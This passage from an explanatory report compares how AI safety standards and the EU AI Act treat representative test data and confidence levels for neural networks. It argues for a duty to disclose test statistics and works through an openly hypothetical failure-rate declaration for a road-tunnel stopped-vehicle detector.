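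| ISO/PAS 8800 | Input space of the AI system | Left to the developer's argument | A required property of datasets | No fixed level | Monitoring after release |
| UL 4600 | ODD | Left to the safety case | Left to the safety case | No fixed level | Safety performance indicators |
| EASA concept paper | ODD parameters | Part of representativeness | Distribution similar to real inputs | Quantified bounds, no fixed level | Recorded data and continuing safety assessment |
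| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Intended purpose and setting | "Appropriate statistical properties" | "Sufficiently representative" | Accuracy figure without an interval | Consistent performance; a monitoring plan under Article 72 |

The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the Act partly because the supporting standards were late. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

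A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching requirements of the Act. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality portal, counts 18 published documents and 35 in preparation from the European committee on AI. But according to the European Parliament's timeline, the only harmonised standard by October 2026 was one on quality management. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body's entry for the robustness standard, gives 4 August 2026 as the project's start date. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that European standards can cite international ones or adopt them in full, so parts of ISO/IEC 24029-3 could still enter the European system.

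### General standard or sector rules

The draft covers every kind of neural network, from speech recognisers to sensors in machines, which is a good reason not to set a sample size or confidence level. The roughly 3,000 failure-free tests needed for a 0.1% bound might take an afternoon for a spam filter, but for a medical network they could mean 3,000 biopsies. The consequences of a failure vary just as much. A single requirement would be too strict for some developers and too lax for others.

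Sector bodies also have better information about how systems are used. A railway institute can supply the mix of line types, and an aviation authority knows which airports an aircraft type serves. For language models, there is no agreed way to write an operational profile, so a general standard that prescribed a method now might soon have to be rewritten.

European law already relies heavily on sector rules. Most of the AI Act, including Articles 10 and 15, does not apply directly to AI in cars, aircraft or trains. Lawmakers must instead take the Act's requirements into account when they write rules for those products. For other regulated products, the 2026 amendment allows the Commission to limit the Act's duties where sector law protects people equally well.

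Each document can leave the detail to another. The AI Act relies on standards, the ISO/IEC draft refers to the "specific use case" and existing good practice, and a sector without its own rules may look to the draft for guidance. A developer could then satisfy all of them without giving a confidence level. Buyers would struggle to compare two products with a measured failure rate of 1% if one was tested 100 times and the other 100,000 times.

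A general standard could require disclosure without fixing any values. The assessor already has the number of tests, the number of failures, the confidence bound and the share of each demand class in the tests, or can calculate them from the results, so reporting them takes almost no effort. Sector rules would then set how low the bound must be and how closely the mix of demand classes in the tests must match the mix in use. Variety between sectors is a convincing argument against a universal threshold, but a much weaker one against a universal duty to report. The frequency of each class in use is the hardest item to disclose, and a developer who doesn't know it could be required to say so.

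### A declaration for a tunnel camera

One example is a network that monitors video from road tunnels and alerts the control room when a vehicle stops in a traffic lane. Annex III includes safety components for managing road traffic, and under the 2026 amendment a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. The tunnel system would therefore probably be high-risk, and the Act's requirements would apply to it from 2 December 2027. The following declaration, whose figures are all invented, would let another assessor check the system's failure rate.

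| Item | Declaration | Required by the ISO/IEC draft? |
|---|---|---|
| System | Software version 4.2, with a named camera model and processor | Partly |
| Domain | One operator's 40 tunnels, with the lights on and at least 50 metres' visibility | Yes |
| Demand | One vehicle stopping in a traffic lane | No |
| Failure | No alert within ten seconds | If the method needs it |
| Threshold | At most 1% of stops missed, set before testing | Yes, without the advance link to a confidence bound |
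| Confidence | 95%, with the 5% risk of error split equally between the tests and the check for unlisted kinds of stop | No |
| Frequencies | 5,000 stops over three years, from alerts, patrol reports and recovery crews' records | Optional |
| Test selection | Random within each class, one recording per incident, none from incidents used in training | Yes, documented and justified |
| Sample size | 820 recordings, all of which must pass | No |
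| Oracle | Two people mark when the vehicle stops, and a third settles differences of over one second | Partly |
| Test result | No failures, so at most 0.56% of listed kinds of stop missed | Measured rate only |
| Unlisted kinds | None in the latest 1,500 stops, so at most 0.25% of use | No |
| Total bound | 0.80% for the logged mix | No |
| Re-testing | Every six months, on all recorded stops | Yes, at an interval based on risk |
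| Changes that end the claim | New software, cameras or tunnels, or a class above its limit | Partly |

The declaration covers only missed stops. False alerts need a separate claim because they arise during ordinary traffic and are naturally counted per hour of video.

The assessor chose the demand classes using the first 3,500 stops in the log, then checked the remaining 1,500 for stops that fitted none of them. A stop for an overturned vehicle would have been one example. The next table gives the mix and the tests.

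| Demand class | Share of logged stops | Tests | Highest share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car or van, clear view | 68% | 450 | 91% |
| Lorry or bus, clear view | 20% | 160 | 32% |
| Motorcycle, clear view | 3% | 60 | 12% |
| Any vehicle in glare near an entrance | 7% | 100 | 20% |
| Any vehicle in spray or thin smoke | 2% | 50 | 10% |

Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives the bound for listed kinds. Half of the 5% error goes to the tests, so $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is $\ln 40$, or 3.69. Cars and vans have the highest ratio of use to tests:

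$$\frac{0.68}{450}\times3.69=0.56\%.$$

Adding 0.25% for unlisted kinds brings the total to about 0.80%. The limits in the last column come from running the formula backwards. As long as every class stays below its limit, the bound for listed kinds is at most 0.75%, so the total, including the 0.25%, is at most 1%.

If the assessor had drawn all 820 tests in the logged proportions, the bound for listed kinds would have been lower (0.45%). But only about 16 tests would have been in spray or smoke, and the claim would have stopped holding once those conditions made up more than about 3% of stops. With 50 tests in those conditions, the claim holds until they reach 10% of stops, which could matter in a wet winter.

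Under this plan, a detector that misses one stop in 1,000 in every class, a tenth of what the threshold permits, has only a 44% chance of passing all 820 tests. A developer who wanted better odds could agree on a larger test that tolerates some failures, provided that both sides set the test size and the number of failures allowed before testing.

The operator records about 830 stops every six months. If the detector misses at most three, those stops alone support the 1% threshold at 95% confidence for that period. This re-test doesn't depend on the class limits or the allowance for unlisted kinds, because the stops come from actual use.

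The re-test depends on the log including stops that the detector missed. If the operator logged only the detector's own alerts, the record would contain no missed stops and the re-test would always pass. Patrol and recovery records capture missed stops when the vehicle needs help, but not when a driver stops for 20 seconds and moves on. The operator could look for those brief stops by having people watch randomly chosen video, but with about one logged stop per 210 hours in each tunnel, finding even 100 stops would take about 21,000 hours of footage. Until somebody does that work, the declaration should define a demand as a stop that leads to an alert, a patrol report or a recovery, and leave out the claim about shorter stops.
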